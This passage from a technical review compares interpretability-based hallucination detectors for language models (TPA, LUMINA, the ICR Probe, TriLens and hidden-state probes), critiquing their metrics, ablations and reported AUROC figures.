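The F1 scores are less favourable. The last column of the next table gives the estimated F1 of a detector that flags every answer. These estimates use counts of hallucinated answers inferred from the published recalls and assume 450 answers per model on RAGTruth.

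| Dataset | Model | TPA | ReDeEP, chunk level | NoVo | Flagging every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama2-7B | 0.724 | 0.719 | 0.706 | about 0.67 |
| RAGTruth | Llama2-13B | 0.798 | 0.759 | 0.773 | about 0.63 |
| RAGTruth | Llama3-8B | 0.784 | 0.695 | 0.780 | about 0.70 |
| RAGTruth | Mistral-7B | 0.870 | – | 0.800 | – |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama2-7B | 0.753 | 0.783 | 0.724 | about 0.73 |
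| Dolly (AC) | Llama2-13B | 0.808 | 0.760 | 0.690 | about 0.71 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama3-8B | 0.753 | 0.710 | 0.632 | about 0.58 |

On Dolly with Llama2-13B, TPA achieves 97% recall but produces many false positives. Its recall and F1 together imply that it flagged roughly 78 of the 100 answers, including about 24 of the 45 that were not hallucinated.

Lu and colleagues report that TPA's half-point gain in F1 over ReDeEP on Llama2-7B is statistically significant. Their test compares TPA's results from five random seeds with a single fixed score for ReDeEP, so it accounts for randomness in training the classifier but not for the choice of test answers. With 450 test answers, a difference this small could easily disappear on a new sample.

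The TPA paper lists wrong AUROCs for several baselines on Dolly. Some are negative, which an AUROC cannot be, so they may be correlation coefficients copied from the wrong column. For ReDeEP, the paper lists 0.514, 0.584 and 0.365 on the two Llama 2 models and Llama3-8B, whereas Sun and colleagues reported 0.795, 0.842 and 0.735 for the chunk-level version. TPA scores 0.713, 0.816 and 0.761, which is lower than Sun and colleagues' figures on both Llama 2 models and higher on Llama3-8B, but the two papers split the data into training and test sets differently.

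The full RAGTruth results also include the duplicated baseline rows from ReDeEP's tables, so they do not show how much TPA improves on simple uncertainty measures for Llama2-13B.

That comparison matters because the seven contributions add up to the token's probability. Lu and colleagues count this as a strength, since a low probability is itself a warning sign. But some of TPA's success may therefore come from the model's confidence rather than from how the method divides the probability. A classifier trained only on the average token probability for each part of speech (18 measurements) would show how much the division adds.

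### The role of the FFN term

In the ablation on RAGTruth, removing either the FFN term or the retrieved-context term consistently lowered F1. Lu and colleagues give the example of a 3.01% drop on Llama2-7B but don't specify which of the two terms was removed. Removing the normalisation term lowered F1 by 5.83% on Llama3-8B. Some other removals helped slightly, such as dropping the current-token term on Mistral-7B.

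These drops are hard to attribute to one component. A classifier given all seven terms can in principle add them up to recover the token's probability. Removing the FFN term prevents this, so F1 could fall even if the FFNs' share had no special connection with hallucination. Adding the final probability as a separate input before removing each term would show how much of the drop comes from losing that component's share.

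Lu and colleagues do not state whether FFN contributions are higher or lower in hallucinated answers, or whether the direction is the same across models. They designed the method partly because they suspected large FFN contributions to named entities, but they do not report this as a finding. ReDeEP's results do not establish the direction either, because a high PKS can come from FFNs that either raise or lower the written token's probability.

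Even if hallucinated answers consistently had lower FFN contributions, the reason could simply be that the model was less confident. If FFNs supply a third of a token's probability, their contribution is 0.3 when the final probability is 0.9, but only 0.1 when it is 0.3. Dividing each contribution by the final probability would help to separate lower confidence from a smaller FFN share.

Lu and colleagues examined their classifiers with SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's score among its inputs. In Llama2-7B, a large contribution from the final normalisation to numerals pushed the score towards "hallucinated", while in Llama2-13B it pushed the score the other way. They suggest that larger models may use normalisation differently to regulate their outputs. The scale of the raw logits could also differ between the two models, which would change the normalisation contribution even if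 normalisation played the same role in both.

The most informative measurement also varied by model. It was the retrieved context's contribution to nouns in the Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B, but its contribution to prepositions in Llama3-8B. Lu and colleagues conclude that the signs of hallucination are specific to each model and that a detector has to learn them from labelled answers.

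## LUMINA and the ICR Probe: two other ways to measure what layers add

ReDeEP, InterpDetect and TPA all decode the residual stream before and after each FFN. Of two other detectors, both from 2025, LUMINA decodes the stream once per layer and tracks how the prediction changes, while the ICR Probe doesn't decode it at all. Both are still meant to show how much a model uses its stored knowledge. A simpler alternative is to train a classifier directly on a hidden state, the vector in the residual stream after a layer.

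### LUMINA's two scores

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, study answers that are unfaithful to retrieved documents, and assume that the documents are correct and sufficient. They have two objections to ReDeEP. Its choice of heads and layers has to be tuned for each model and dataset, and its experiments link the scores to hallucination without checking that they measure the use of context or memory. LUMINA therefore selects no heads or layers. A token's hallucination score is

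λ × (internal knowledge) − (1 − λ) × (context use)

with λ fixed at 0.5, and an answer's score is the average over its tokens.

To measure context use, Yeh and colleagues run the model over the same answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with documents that belong to another question. They compare the two next-token distributions by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that takes the similarity between tokens into account. With the similarity measure they chose, the formula simplifies to

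context use = ½ ‖μ − μ′‖²

where μ is the probability-weighted average of the token embeddings, each scaled to length one, and μ′ is the same average with the unrelated documents. If the documents move the whole prediction from one token to another with an unrelated embedding, the score is 1. If the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, as the names of two weekdays might, it is only 0.2, although the answer has changed just as completely. The score also ignores which token the model goes on to write, so a token that contradicts the documents can still get a high value.

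The measure of internal knowledge is the information processing rate. Let qₗ be the logit-lens probability, after layer l, of the token that ends up most probable, q_L its final probability, and Hₗ the logit-lens entropy after layer l. The rate is

R = Σ l × (1 − min(qₗ/q_L, 1)) / Σ (l/Hₗ)

Both sums run over every layer except the last. The numerator is large if the eventual top token is still far from its final probability in late layers. Yeh and colleagues take this to mean that the model adds a lot of information across its layers.

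LUMINA describes the denominator as giving more weight to layers with confident predictions. But the denominator is a single number for the whole network, and its effect is clearer when both sums are divided by Σ l. R is then the average shortfall in the top token's probability multiplied by the harmonic mean of the entropy, with later layers counting more in both averages. The rate therefore rises with the model's uncertainty as well as with late changes.

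Suppose a model has four layers and a vocabulary of three tokens, and the top token has probability 0.8 after the final layer. In each of three cases, the lens gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) after layer 1. After layers 2 and 3, it gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in the first case, still gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) in the second, and favours a rival token with (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) in the third.

| Prediction in layers 2 and 3 | Average shortfall | Average entropy (nats) | Rate |
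|---|---|---|---|
| Already settled | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 1.09 | 0.54 |
| Confident in a rival | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The rate is almost the same for a model with no clear prediction as for one that reverses a confident prediction. In both cases, the rate doesn't show that the added information came from memory, because each reading covers a whole layer, including what attention brought in from the documents. PKS is more specific in this respect because it isolates what the FFN adds.

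In practice, Yeh and colleagues multiply the rate by the sampled token's probability divided by the top token's. If the model samples a token with probability 0.1 when the top token has probability 0.8, the internal-knowledge score falls to an eighth of its unadjusted value, which makes the improbable token look less suspicious.

### How well LUMINA works

Yeh and colleagues tested four predictions that should hold if the scores measure what they are supposed to. Context use should be higher with documents than without, and higher in summaries than in answers to questions. The processing rate should be higher without documents than with them, and higher when the model writes text from structured data than when it summarises. All four predictions held in all four models, with p-values below 0.001.

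However, the tests used more than 65,000 tokens, so even tiny differences would be statistically significant. The smallest test statistic, 6.2 for context use in Mistral-7B's summaries, corresponds to a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations if the tokens were split evenly between the two tasks. The effects of removing the documents were much larger. Contrary to Yeh and colleagues' claim, passing the tests also doesn't establish their interpretation, because a pure measure of uncertainty would probably also rise when the documents are missing.

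The next table compares the AUROC of LUMINA with those of ReDeEP, length-normalised entropy and SAPLMA. SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, trains a small neural network on the last token's hidden state, taken here from layer 20.

| Dataset | Model | LUMINA | ReDeEP | Length-normalised entropy | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama2-7B | 0.765 | 0.727 | 0.696 | 0.651 |
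| RAGTruth | Llama2-13B | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.768 | 0.834 |
| RAGTruth | Llama3-8B | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.707 | – |
| RAGTruth | Mistral-7B | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.807 |
| HalluRAG | Llama2-7B | 0.915 | 0.677 | 0.910 | 0.881 |
| HalluRAG | Llama2-13B | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.783 | 0.893 |
| HalluRAG | Mistral-7B | 0.990 | 0.787 | 0.919 | 0.967 |

LUMINA beats ReDeEP in six of the seven comparisons. On RAGTruth its lead is at most about five points. It is slightly behind on Llama3-8B, with an AUROC of 0.745, but the paper's ablation gives the complete detector 0.770, which would put it ahead.

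LUMINA leads ReDeEP by 15 to 24 points on HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The published precision and recall figures imply that this test set has only 79 answers per model, of which 20, 12 and 10 were hallucinated for the three models. ReDeEP's AUROCs have standard errors of about 0.07 to 0.09, so LUMINA is probably better on this dataset, but the margin is uncertain. Length-normalised entropy does almost as well as LUMINA on Llama2-7B without reading any internal layer.

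These results also provide a baseline comparison missing from ReDeEP's tables, which contain duplicated baseline rows. When Yeh and colleagues ran ReDeEP on RAGTruth with Llama2-13B, it still beat length-normalised entropy, but by only about four points.

Yeh and colleagues also tested the two parts of the rate separately. LUMINA's AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.611 and 0.801 with only the layer-weighted shortfall, and between 0.672 and 0.843 with only the entropy term. The entropy term did better in all four models, so uncertainty in the middle of the network may be much of what the rate detects.

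LUMINA needs no trained classifier, but it still needs some tuning. The fixed value of λ was best for two of the models on RAGTruth, while 0.2 was best for the other two, with a difference of less than 0.025 in the area under the precision-recall curve. The right balance also depends on the task. GPT-5 attributed 64% of 50 missed hallucinations to the generally low scores of summaries, where averaging can hide a single false claim, as it can in ReDeEP. LUMINA is somewhat faster than ReDeEP (0.54 to 0.88 seconds per answer, compared with 0.72 to 1.17), partly because it applies the lens once per layer instead of twice.

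### The ICR Score

In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study wrong answers to questions. Their ICR Score (Information Contribution to Residual Stream) is meant to show whether attention or the FFN determined a layer's update. They did not simply compare the sizes of the two writes, because a large FFN write might only reinforce what attention had just added.

For the token at position i in layer l, the calculation has four steps:

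1. Average the raw attention scores over all heads and apply a softmax. The result is a distribution over the tokens in the text.
2. Subtract the state before the layer from the state after it. The difference is the full update, Δxᵢ = aₗ + mₗ.
3. Measure how far the update points towards each token's state, using pⱼ = (Δxᵢ · xⱼ)/‖xᵢ‖, and turn these values into a second distribution with a softmax.
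4. Keep the 20 tokens with the most attention and compute the JSD between the two distributions.

A low score means the update points towards the tokens that received attention, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that attention drove the update. They attribute a high score to the FFN.

Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the update's values for them are 2.2 and 0, the softmax gives about 0.90 and 0.10, and the score is close to zero. If the values are equal, the softmax gives 0.5 for each, and the score is about 0.10 nats.

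The second result could occur without the FFN. Each attention head multiplies the tokens' states by trained matrices before adding the result to the stream, and these matrices can turn the states in any direction. If the FFN added nothing and the heads turned the attended information at right angles to both tokens' states, the score would still be 0.10. The score also depends on the size of the update, because the softmax exaggerates differences between large values. A high score therefore shows a mismatch between the update and the attention pattern, but not which block caused it.

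How the score changes across layers gives another reason for doubt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was low in the first few layers, peaked around layers 10 to 15, and fell again after layer 21. Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that attention dominates in the early and late layers and FFNs in the middle. But they also cite a study of arithmetic that found FFNs most influential in early and late layers and attention in the middle. The pattern was very similar across four datasets, so the score is a stable property of the model, even though it is unclear what it measures.

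### From the score to the ICR Probe

The ICR Probe averages each layer's scores over the answer's tokens to get one number per layer. A neural network with four layers of weights takes these 28 to 42 numbers as input. It has fewer than 16,000 parameters, compared with about 110,000 for SAPLMA. Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 examples from each of four question-answering datasets and used 80% for training. The AUROCs are much more precise than those on HalluRAG because each dataset has about 2,000 test answers.

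| Dataset | Gemma-2-9B: ICR Probe | Gemma-2-9B: SAPLMA | Qwen2.5-7B: ICR Probe | Qwen2.5-7B: SAPLMA | Llama-3-8B: ICR Probe | Llama-3-8B: SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.844 | 0.810 | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.760 | 0.724 |
| SQuAD | 0.814 | 0.718 | 0.746 | 0.693 | 0.763 | 0.711 |
| HotpotQA | 0.841 | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.775 | 0.798 | 0.770 |
| TriviaQA | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.823 | 0.733 | 0.765 |

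The ICR Probe scores higher in ten of twelve comparisons, often by two to five points. SAPLMA scores higher on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The ICR Probe also scores higher on all four datasets with the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

In an ablation on Gemma-2, Zhang and colleagues removed the comparison with attention by replacing the attention distribution with a uniform one, so the score measured only how concentrated the update's directions were. The AUROCs fell by 3 to 6 points, to between 0.772 and 0.799. The detector kept more than four-fifths of its margin above guessing, so most of its performance doesn't depend on the comparison that is supposed to separate attention from the FFN. Its lead over SAPLMA does depend on the comparison, since SAPLMA beats the ablated version on three of the four datasets.

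Removing the middle third of the layers lowered the AUROC the most on three datasets. On HaluEval, removing the last third lowered it more, from 0.844 to 0.729.

The classifier's depth mattered even more than the attention comparison. On TriviaQA with Gemma-2, a classifier with one layer of weights reached 0.641, two layers reached 0.740 and four reached 0.800. The one-layer classifier is probably logistic regression, which the paper's pseudocode describes, although the main text describes the deeper network. If high scores simply meant too much parametric knowledge, a weighted sum of them should have done better than 0.641, so the useful information seems to be in how the scores of different layers combine.

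### Lens readings and hidden states side by side

SAPLMA served as a baseline in these papers, and a baseline's results depend on how carefully researchers tune it. Studies that use the same classifier to compare several internal features are more informative.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained random forests to predict whether models had correctly answered factual questions when given no documents. The logit-lens features were the entropy of each layer's reading and several measures of how highly that reading ranked the written token. The hidden-state classifier used the answer's first token at the single best layer, and PKS came from all layers. The values are AUROCs.

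| Model | Logit lens, TriviaQA | Hidden state, TriviaQA | PKS, TriviaQA | Logit lens, MMLU | Hidden state, MMLU | PKS, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.790 | 0.647 | 0.729 | 0.798 | 0.740 | 0.537 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.847 | 0.631 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.684 | – |
| Llama2-7B | 0.835 | 0.647 | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.576 | 0.543 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.747 | 0.616 | 0.723 | 0.843 | 0.736 | 0.555 |
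| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.826 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.939 | 0.728 | 0.541 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.812 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.538 |

In every case, reading each layer once worked better than comparing the readings before and after its FFN. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, PKS was close to guessing. The lens features had an advantage because they include the written token's rank and probability, which PKS ignores. Liu and colleagues also expected a high PKS to accompany correct answers, the opposite of its meaning in ReDeEP, because a model without documents has to answer from memory.

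Tuned lenses, available for the three Llama models, did slightly worse than the logit lens in all six comparisons. The logit lens's mismatched coordinates therefore didn't visibly hurt hallucination detection here.

The lens features also had a higher AUROC than hidden states in eleven of twelve cases, but each approach had the higher accuracy in six. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, hidden states had the higher accuracy (0.782 against 0.751) but the lower AUROC (0.774 against 0.826). The hidden-state AUROCs may have been computed from yes-or-no verdicts and the lens AUROCs from graded scores. An AUROC computed from verdicts is close to the accuracy when right and wrong answers are about equally common, as they are here. The hidden-state classifier also used only one token and one layer. The study therefore gives good reason to prefer lens readings of whole layers to PKS, but weaker reason to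 prefer them to hidden states.

*What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B on questions and news summaries. Classifiers trained on the last layer's hidden state reached accuracies of 0.74 to 0.78, while those trained on token probabilities and ranks decoded at each layer reached only 0.53 to 0.67. The strongest feature on summaries was the share of attention that went to earlier text, which gave accuracies of 0.83 and 0.87. A JSD feature scored 0.51 to 0.53, but the paper doesn't define which distributions the feature compares, so this is not evidence against PKS. The average hidden-state values looked almost the same for factual and hallucinated answers even though classifiers could distinguish them, so plots of averages can be a poor guide to what a feature contains.

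*Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* (Lee and Yoshinaga, 2026), a conference paper published without peer review, gives the closest match between the two approaches. Lee and Yoshinaga asked models whether given statements were true. At each layer, they applied the logit lens and recorded the logits of six words ("True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect"), averaging over variants in spelling and capitalisation. They then gave the values from across the layers, called the logit trajectory, to the same kind of neural network they used for SAPLMA. For Llama-3.1-8B, the trajectory contains at most 192 numbers, while SAPLMA uses a vector of 4,096.

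On topics left out of training, SAPLMA was more accurate than the trajectories in five of six models, by 0.3 to 2 percentage points. In the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, the trajectories were more accurate by 0.2 points. The trajectories retain nearly all the information that SAPLMA finds, but the task suits them unusually well because the model has to answer "True" or "False", and an open question has no such fixed list of words to follow.

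Most of the accuracy in the larger models also comes from the models' own answers. Llama-3.1-8B judged 90.0% of the statements correctly by itself, and the trajectories raised this to 90.7%. They added much only in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, where accuracy rose from 50.8% to 73.9%. In wrong answers, the gap between the "true" and "false" words was narrower and less stable, which suggests that the trajectories partly measure uncertainty, as LUMINA's entropy term does.

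Hidden-state probes may not need to be complex either. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that the hidden states of hallucinated and correct answers differed mainly by a shift in one direction. When they removed that direction, detection fell to chance. A linear probe (logistic regression) reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more complex designs. They limit their claims to a controlled setting with paired examples, which are probably easier to separate than answers in real use.

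Yeh and colleagues' objection to choosing layers also applies to hidden-state probes such as SAPLMA, which depends on one selected layer. Newer methods reduce this dependence. Lee and colleagues combined a band of neighbouring layers and matched the performance of the best single layer without having to identify it in advance. Wang's *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) selects a layer using an estimate of how many dimensions its states effectively occupy. This criterion picked the best or nearly the best layer across several models and tasks, usually in the middle of the network.

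## TriLens: the entropy of attention, feed-forward and residual readings

In LUMINA's ablation, the entropy of the logit-lens readings was a better sign of hallucination than late changes in the top token's probability. TriLens, which Yang and colleagues released in 2026, uses only entropy. It applies the logit lens at three places in every layer and trains a probe on the entropies of the readings. A hallucination here is a wrong answer to a question. Three of the four test datasets come with a passage that should contain the answer. The fourth, TriviaQA, has no passage in this setup, so the model must judge answers from memory.

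### Three entropies per layer

TriLens reads the attention write, the FFN write and the state after the FFN:

H_a = H(lens(aₗ)), H_m = H(lens(mₗ)), H_x = H(lens(xₗ))

With L layers, this gives 3L numbers per answer, which is 84 for Qwen2.5-7B, 96 for Llama-3-8B and 126 for Gemma-2-9B. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2025) had already summarised each layer of the residual stream by the entropy of its logit-lens prediction. Yang and colleagues add the entropies of the attention and feed-forward outputs, each read separately, and use the entropies to detect hallucinations.

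TriLens predicts that attention and the FFN will favour the same token when an answer is correct, so the readings will sharpen with depth. It suggests that when an answer is wrong, attention may still bring in the right information from the passage and the FFN may partly recall the right answer, while the text already contains the wrong one. This is nearly the reverse of ReDeEP's account, because here the FFN's stored knowledge helps expose an error instead of causing it.

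However, the account does not explain why entropy should rise. An FFN write that strongly promotes the right token has low entropy regardless of which token the text contains. If attention and the FFN both promote the right answer, they agree, so the conflict is between the model and the text.

In Llama-3-8B, the 96 readings take about 50 billion multiplications per token, several times the 8 billion or so that the model needs to process the token. Each reading multiplies a vector of 4,096 numbers by an unembedding matrix with about 128,000 rows, which takes roughly 0.5 billion multiplications. Storage is less of a problem because the program computes each entropy immediately and discards the distribution. Keeping all 96 distributions would take about 49 megabytes per token.

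### What normalisation does to an isolated write

The models in this study use root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation, which divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries and then applies a learned scaling, g:

Norm(z) = g × z / √(mean of z²)

Multiplying z by any positive number multiplies the divisor by the same number, so the result does not change. In practice the formula also includes a tiny constant, but it matters only for vectors close to zero. The entropy of an isolated write therefore depends on its direction and hardly at all on its size.

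For example, suppose a model's vectors have three entries, g is 1, and each normalised entry is one token's logit. The state before the FFN is (0, 2, 0), which the lens decodes as probabilities of about (0.13, 0.74, 0.13). Two FFN writes point in the same direction, but one is a hundred times as long as the other.

| FFN write | Entropy of the write alone (nats) | Lens reading after the FFN | JSD across the FFN (nats) |
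|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, −2) | 0.736 | (0.47, 0.47, 0.06) | 0.072 |
| (0.02, 0, −0.02) | 0.736 | (0.13, 0.74, 0.13) | 0.00001 |

The long write makes the first token as likely as the second, and the short one changes almost nothing. ReDeEP's PKS is the JSD in the last column, so it would differ greatly between the two cases, while H_m is the same in both. H_m measures how narrowly the direction of an FFN's write points towards particular tokens, not how much stored knowledge the FFN added. An FFN that contributes almost nothing therefore gets the same weight in the data as one that dominates its layer. The size of a write can still affect the detector indirectly, through the entropy of the state after the FFN.

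### Results on four question-answering datasets

The datasets are the question-answering part of HaluEval, SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues sampled 10,000 examples from each, half of them labelled hallucinated, and used 80% for training. The split is "group-preserving", which presumably means that answers to the same question are never divided between training and held-out data. This would prevent the kind of leak that may have affected InterpDetect. All results are averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations of at most about half a point in the main results.

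The main detector is a neural network with three hidden layers. It has the same design as the ICR Probe's classifier but takes a larger input. Yang and colleagues also trained a linear probe. The table gives AUROCs from their paper.

| Model | Dataset | TriLens, neural network | TriLens, linear probe | ICR Probe | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | HaluEval | 0.928 | 0.896 | 0.844 | 0.812 |
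| Gemma-2-9B | SQuAD2.0 | 0.927 | 0.900 | 0.814 | 0.741 |
| Gemma-2-9B | HotpotQA | 0.943 | 0.920 | 0.841 | 0.833 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 0.911 | 0.886 | 0.800 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HaluEval | 0.905 | 0.860 | 0.808 | 0.773 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SQuAD2.0 | 0.906 | 0.870 | 0.738 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.924 | 0.875 | 0.787 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.810 | 0.778 | 0.775 | 0.830 |
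| Llama-3-8B | HaluEval | 0.914 | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.732 |
| Llama-3-8B | SQuAD2.0 | 0.917 | 0.881 | 0.757 | 0.704 |
| Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.791 | 0.777 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.740 | 0.759 |

With the neural network, TriLens has the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 rows, even when compared with four weaker baselines left out of the table. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where the hidden-state classifier SAPLMA is two points ahead. TriLens beats the ICR Probe in every row, by an average of 12.1 points. With the linear probe, its average lead over the ICR Probe is about 9 points.

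### Doubts about the baseline figures

Yang and colleagues state that they ran every baseline on the same examples as TriLens, but their results give reason to doubt this. For Gemma-2-9B, the four AUROCs they report for the ICR Probe are identical, to four decimal places, to those that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. Yet the TriLens paper lists one of the four under SQuAD2.0, while the ICR Probe paper lists it under the original SQuAD, a different dataset.

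A later table in the TriLens paper covers a probe trained on all four datasets at once. It lists twelve ICR Probe results across all three models as reruns, but all twelve are identical to the published figures. In an anonymous version of the paper, Yang and colleagues label the ICR Probe's values in one plot as "reported". They also give TriLens's smallest and largest gains as 4.2 and 16.0 points, which are the gains over the published figures. The gains calculated from the main table are 3.5 and 16.8 points.

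In the main table, all 24 baseline results for Llama-3-8B (six methods on four datasets) differ from the corresponding figures in the ICR Probe paper by between 0.005 and 0.008, some upwards and some downwards. Reruns on newly prepared data would normally vary more, with some results almost matching the old values and others far from them, especially where the dataset itself has changed. The TriLens paper does not comment on the resemblance.

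The detectors in the two papers were probably tested on different kinds of text. The worked examples in the ICR Probe paper are responses the model generated, while TriLens uses supplied answers for at least some datasets. If the baseline figures come from the earlier paper, the 12.1-point difference compares detectors tested on different text. Comparisons between different sets of TriLens's own measurements do not depend on the baselines, so they are better evidence of what the readings contribute.

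### Reading the state before the FFN

One of these comparisons comes close to testing the before-and-after idea behind ReDeEP. Yang and colleagues started with the residual entropies H_x alone and added different readings, such as the entropy of uₗ, the state before the FFN, or that of aₗ + mₗ, the layer's whole write, read in isolation. The values are average AUROCs over the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

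| Entropies given to the probe | Numbers per layer | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| State after the FFN | 1 | 0.814 | 0.817 |
| States before and after the FFN | 2 | 0.833 | 0.827 |
| State after the FFN, combined write | 2 | 0.860 | 0.850 |
| State after the FFN, attention write, FFN write (TriLens) | 3 | 0.878 | 0.869 |

With both states available, a linear probe can use the change in entropy across each FFN. This improves the AUROC by 2.0 points, compared with 6.4 points for the two separate writes. TriLens has the highest AUROC in all 12 cases with the linear probe and in 11 with the neural network.

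The neural network's results give even less support for reading the state before the FFN. In another control, Yang and colleagues gave the network three copies of the residual entropies. The copies add no information, but they raised the average AUROC from 0.817 to 0.829, slightly more than adding the state before the FFN did. The one-point gain from that state may therefore come from how the network trains on a larger input. The linear probe gained nothing from copies, so its two-point gain from the state before the FFN is more likely to be real.

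The state before the FFN might add little because the probe already has the entropy of the stream after every layer, which shows how much the prediction sharpened or spread from one layer to the next. The extra reading only separates that change into the parts due to attention and the FFN.

But the test does not rule out PKS, because some changes, such as two tokens swapping probabilities, affect the JSD but not the entropies. Yang and colleagues could have tested PKS directly by giving the probe the JSD between uₗ and xₗ at each layer, but they do not report doing so.

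The third row of the table shows that most of TriLens's gain comes from reading what a layer adds separately from what is already in the residual stream, rather than from separating attention from the FFN. With the linear probe, reading the combined attention and FFN write gives 4.7 of the 6.4 points. Separating the two gives the remaining 1.7 or so, though it also gives the probe one more number per layer.

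The three entropies need to stay separate. When Yang and colleagues replaced them with their average at each layer, the neural network's mean AUROC fell to 0.811, below the result for residual entropy alone. Compressing them to the same number of inputs with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most in the training data, gave 0.853. So the advantage over residual entropy does not come only from having three times as many inputs.

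### Two sets of neural-network results

The neural network's average AUROC is 0.869 in these controls but 0.909 in the main results, although both averages are for the same detector on the same 12 combinations and the paper describes the protocol as the same. The linear average is 0.878 in both.

The discrepancy also affects residual entropy alone, which averages 0.868 in the pathway ablation and 0.817 in the controls. It is largest for Llama-3-8B on HaluEval, where the two figures are 0.871 and 0.764. Since the linear results agree, the measurements are probably the same, and the difference most likely arose when training or evaluating the network. In the Llama case, the linear probe reaches 0.825, six points above the network's 0.764. A network with hidden layers can represent nearly anything that a linear probe can, so the lower score suggests that the network was poorly trained or overfitted.

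The paper gives no explanation. The controls may have used fewer training steps or less data, or the main results may come from the best point in training and the controls from the final one. Selecting the best point would be a problem if the researchers did it by performance on the test set. The paper describes only a training set and a test set, and does not say what data, if any, they used to decide when the network was good enough. There is no evidence that they used the test set, but until someone reproduces the main results, the linear results are the safer guide to how well TriLens works.

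### What each pathway adds

The pathway ablation uses the neural network from the main results. It always includes the residual entropies and adds one or both writes. These are averages over the four datasets:

| Entropies used | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual state only | 0.874 | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.868 |
| Residual state and attention write | 0.914 | 0.874 | 0.903 | 0.897 |
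| Residual state and FFN write | 0.902 | 0.871 | 0.905 | 0.893 |
| All three | 0.927 | 0.886 | 0.915 | 0.909 |
| All three, plus attention-FFN disagreement | 0.928 | 0.887 | 0.917 | 0.911 |

Adding either the attention or the FFN entropy improves on the residual entropy alone in all 12 cases, and adding both improves on adding either one. When the probe already has the residual and attention entropies, the FFN entropy adds 0.4 to 2.3 points, or 1.2 on average. The attention entropy adds 1.7 on average to the other two. The FFN readings therefore contribute some information that the other two lack, but a detector without them would perform only slightly worse. Yang and colleagues report no result for FFN entropy by itself.

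If FFNs supply stored facts and attention supplies the context, the FFN entropy should be most useful on TriviaQA, which provides no passage. This holds for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, where the FFN write helps about one point more than the attention write on TriviaQA. In Gemma-2-9B, the attention write helps more on all four datasets, with a lead of 2.3 points on TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's design may explain the difference, because some of its attention layers can access only a limited stretch of recent text, but they did not test this.

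The last row of the table adds the JSD between the lens readings of the attention write and the FFN write, which measures how much their token distributions differ. Adding it changes the AUROC by 0.1 points on average and by no more than 0.6 in any case. This gives little support to the idea, which partly motivates the method, that the two pathways diverge when an answer is wrong. The JSD might still predict hallucination by itself and add little here because the entropies already contain the same information, but the paper does not report how well it works alone. Like H_m, the JSD ignores the size of the writes.

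### Entropy compared with DoLa-style features

*DoLa* (2023) generates text by contrasting the last layer's prediction with an earlier layer's, to make the output more factual. Yang and colleagues used the same contrast to detect hallucinations. At each layer, they computed the JSD between the lens reading of the residual stream and the model's final prediction, then gave these numbers to the same neural network.

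Their table does not name the model, but three of the four TriLens results are identical to those for Llama-3-8B and the fourth is within about 0.1 points. The second column below adds Llama-3-8B's pathway ablation results for residual entropy alone.

| Dataset | DoLa-style JSD | Residual entropy alone | All three entropies | All three, plus DoLa-style JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.762 | 0.871 | 0.914 | 0.916 |
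| SQuAD2.0 | 0.854 | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| HotpotQA | 0.893 | 0.912 | 0.943 | 0.942 |
| TriviaQA | 0.868 | 0.854 | 0.886 | 0.886 |

TriLens beats the DoLa-style Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) by 7 points on average, and combining the two improves on TriLens by less than 0.1 points. But TriLens uses three numbers per layer and reads the attention and feed-forward outputs separately, while the JSD uses one number per layer and reads only the residual stream. A fairer comparison is with residual entropy alone, which leads the JSD by about 4 points on average but is slightly behind on TriviaQA.

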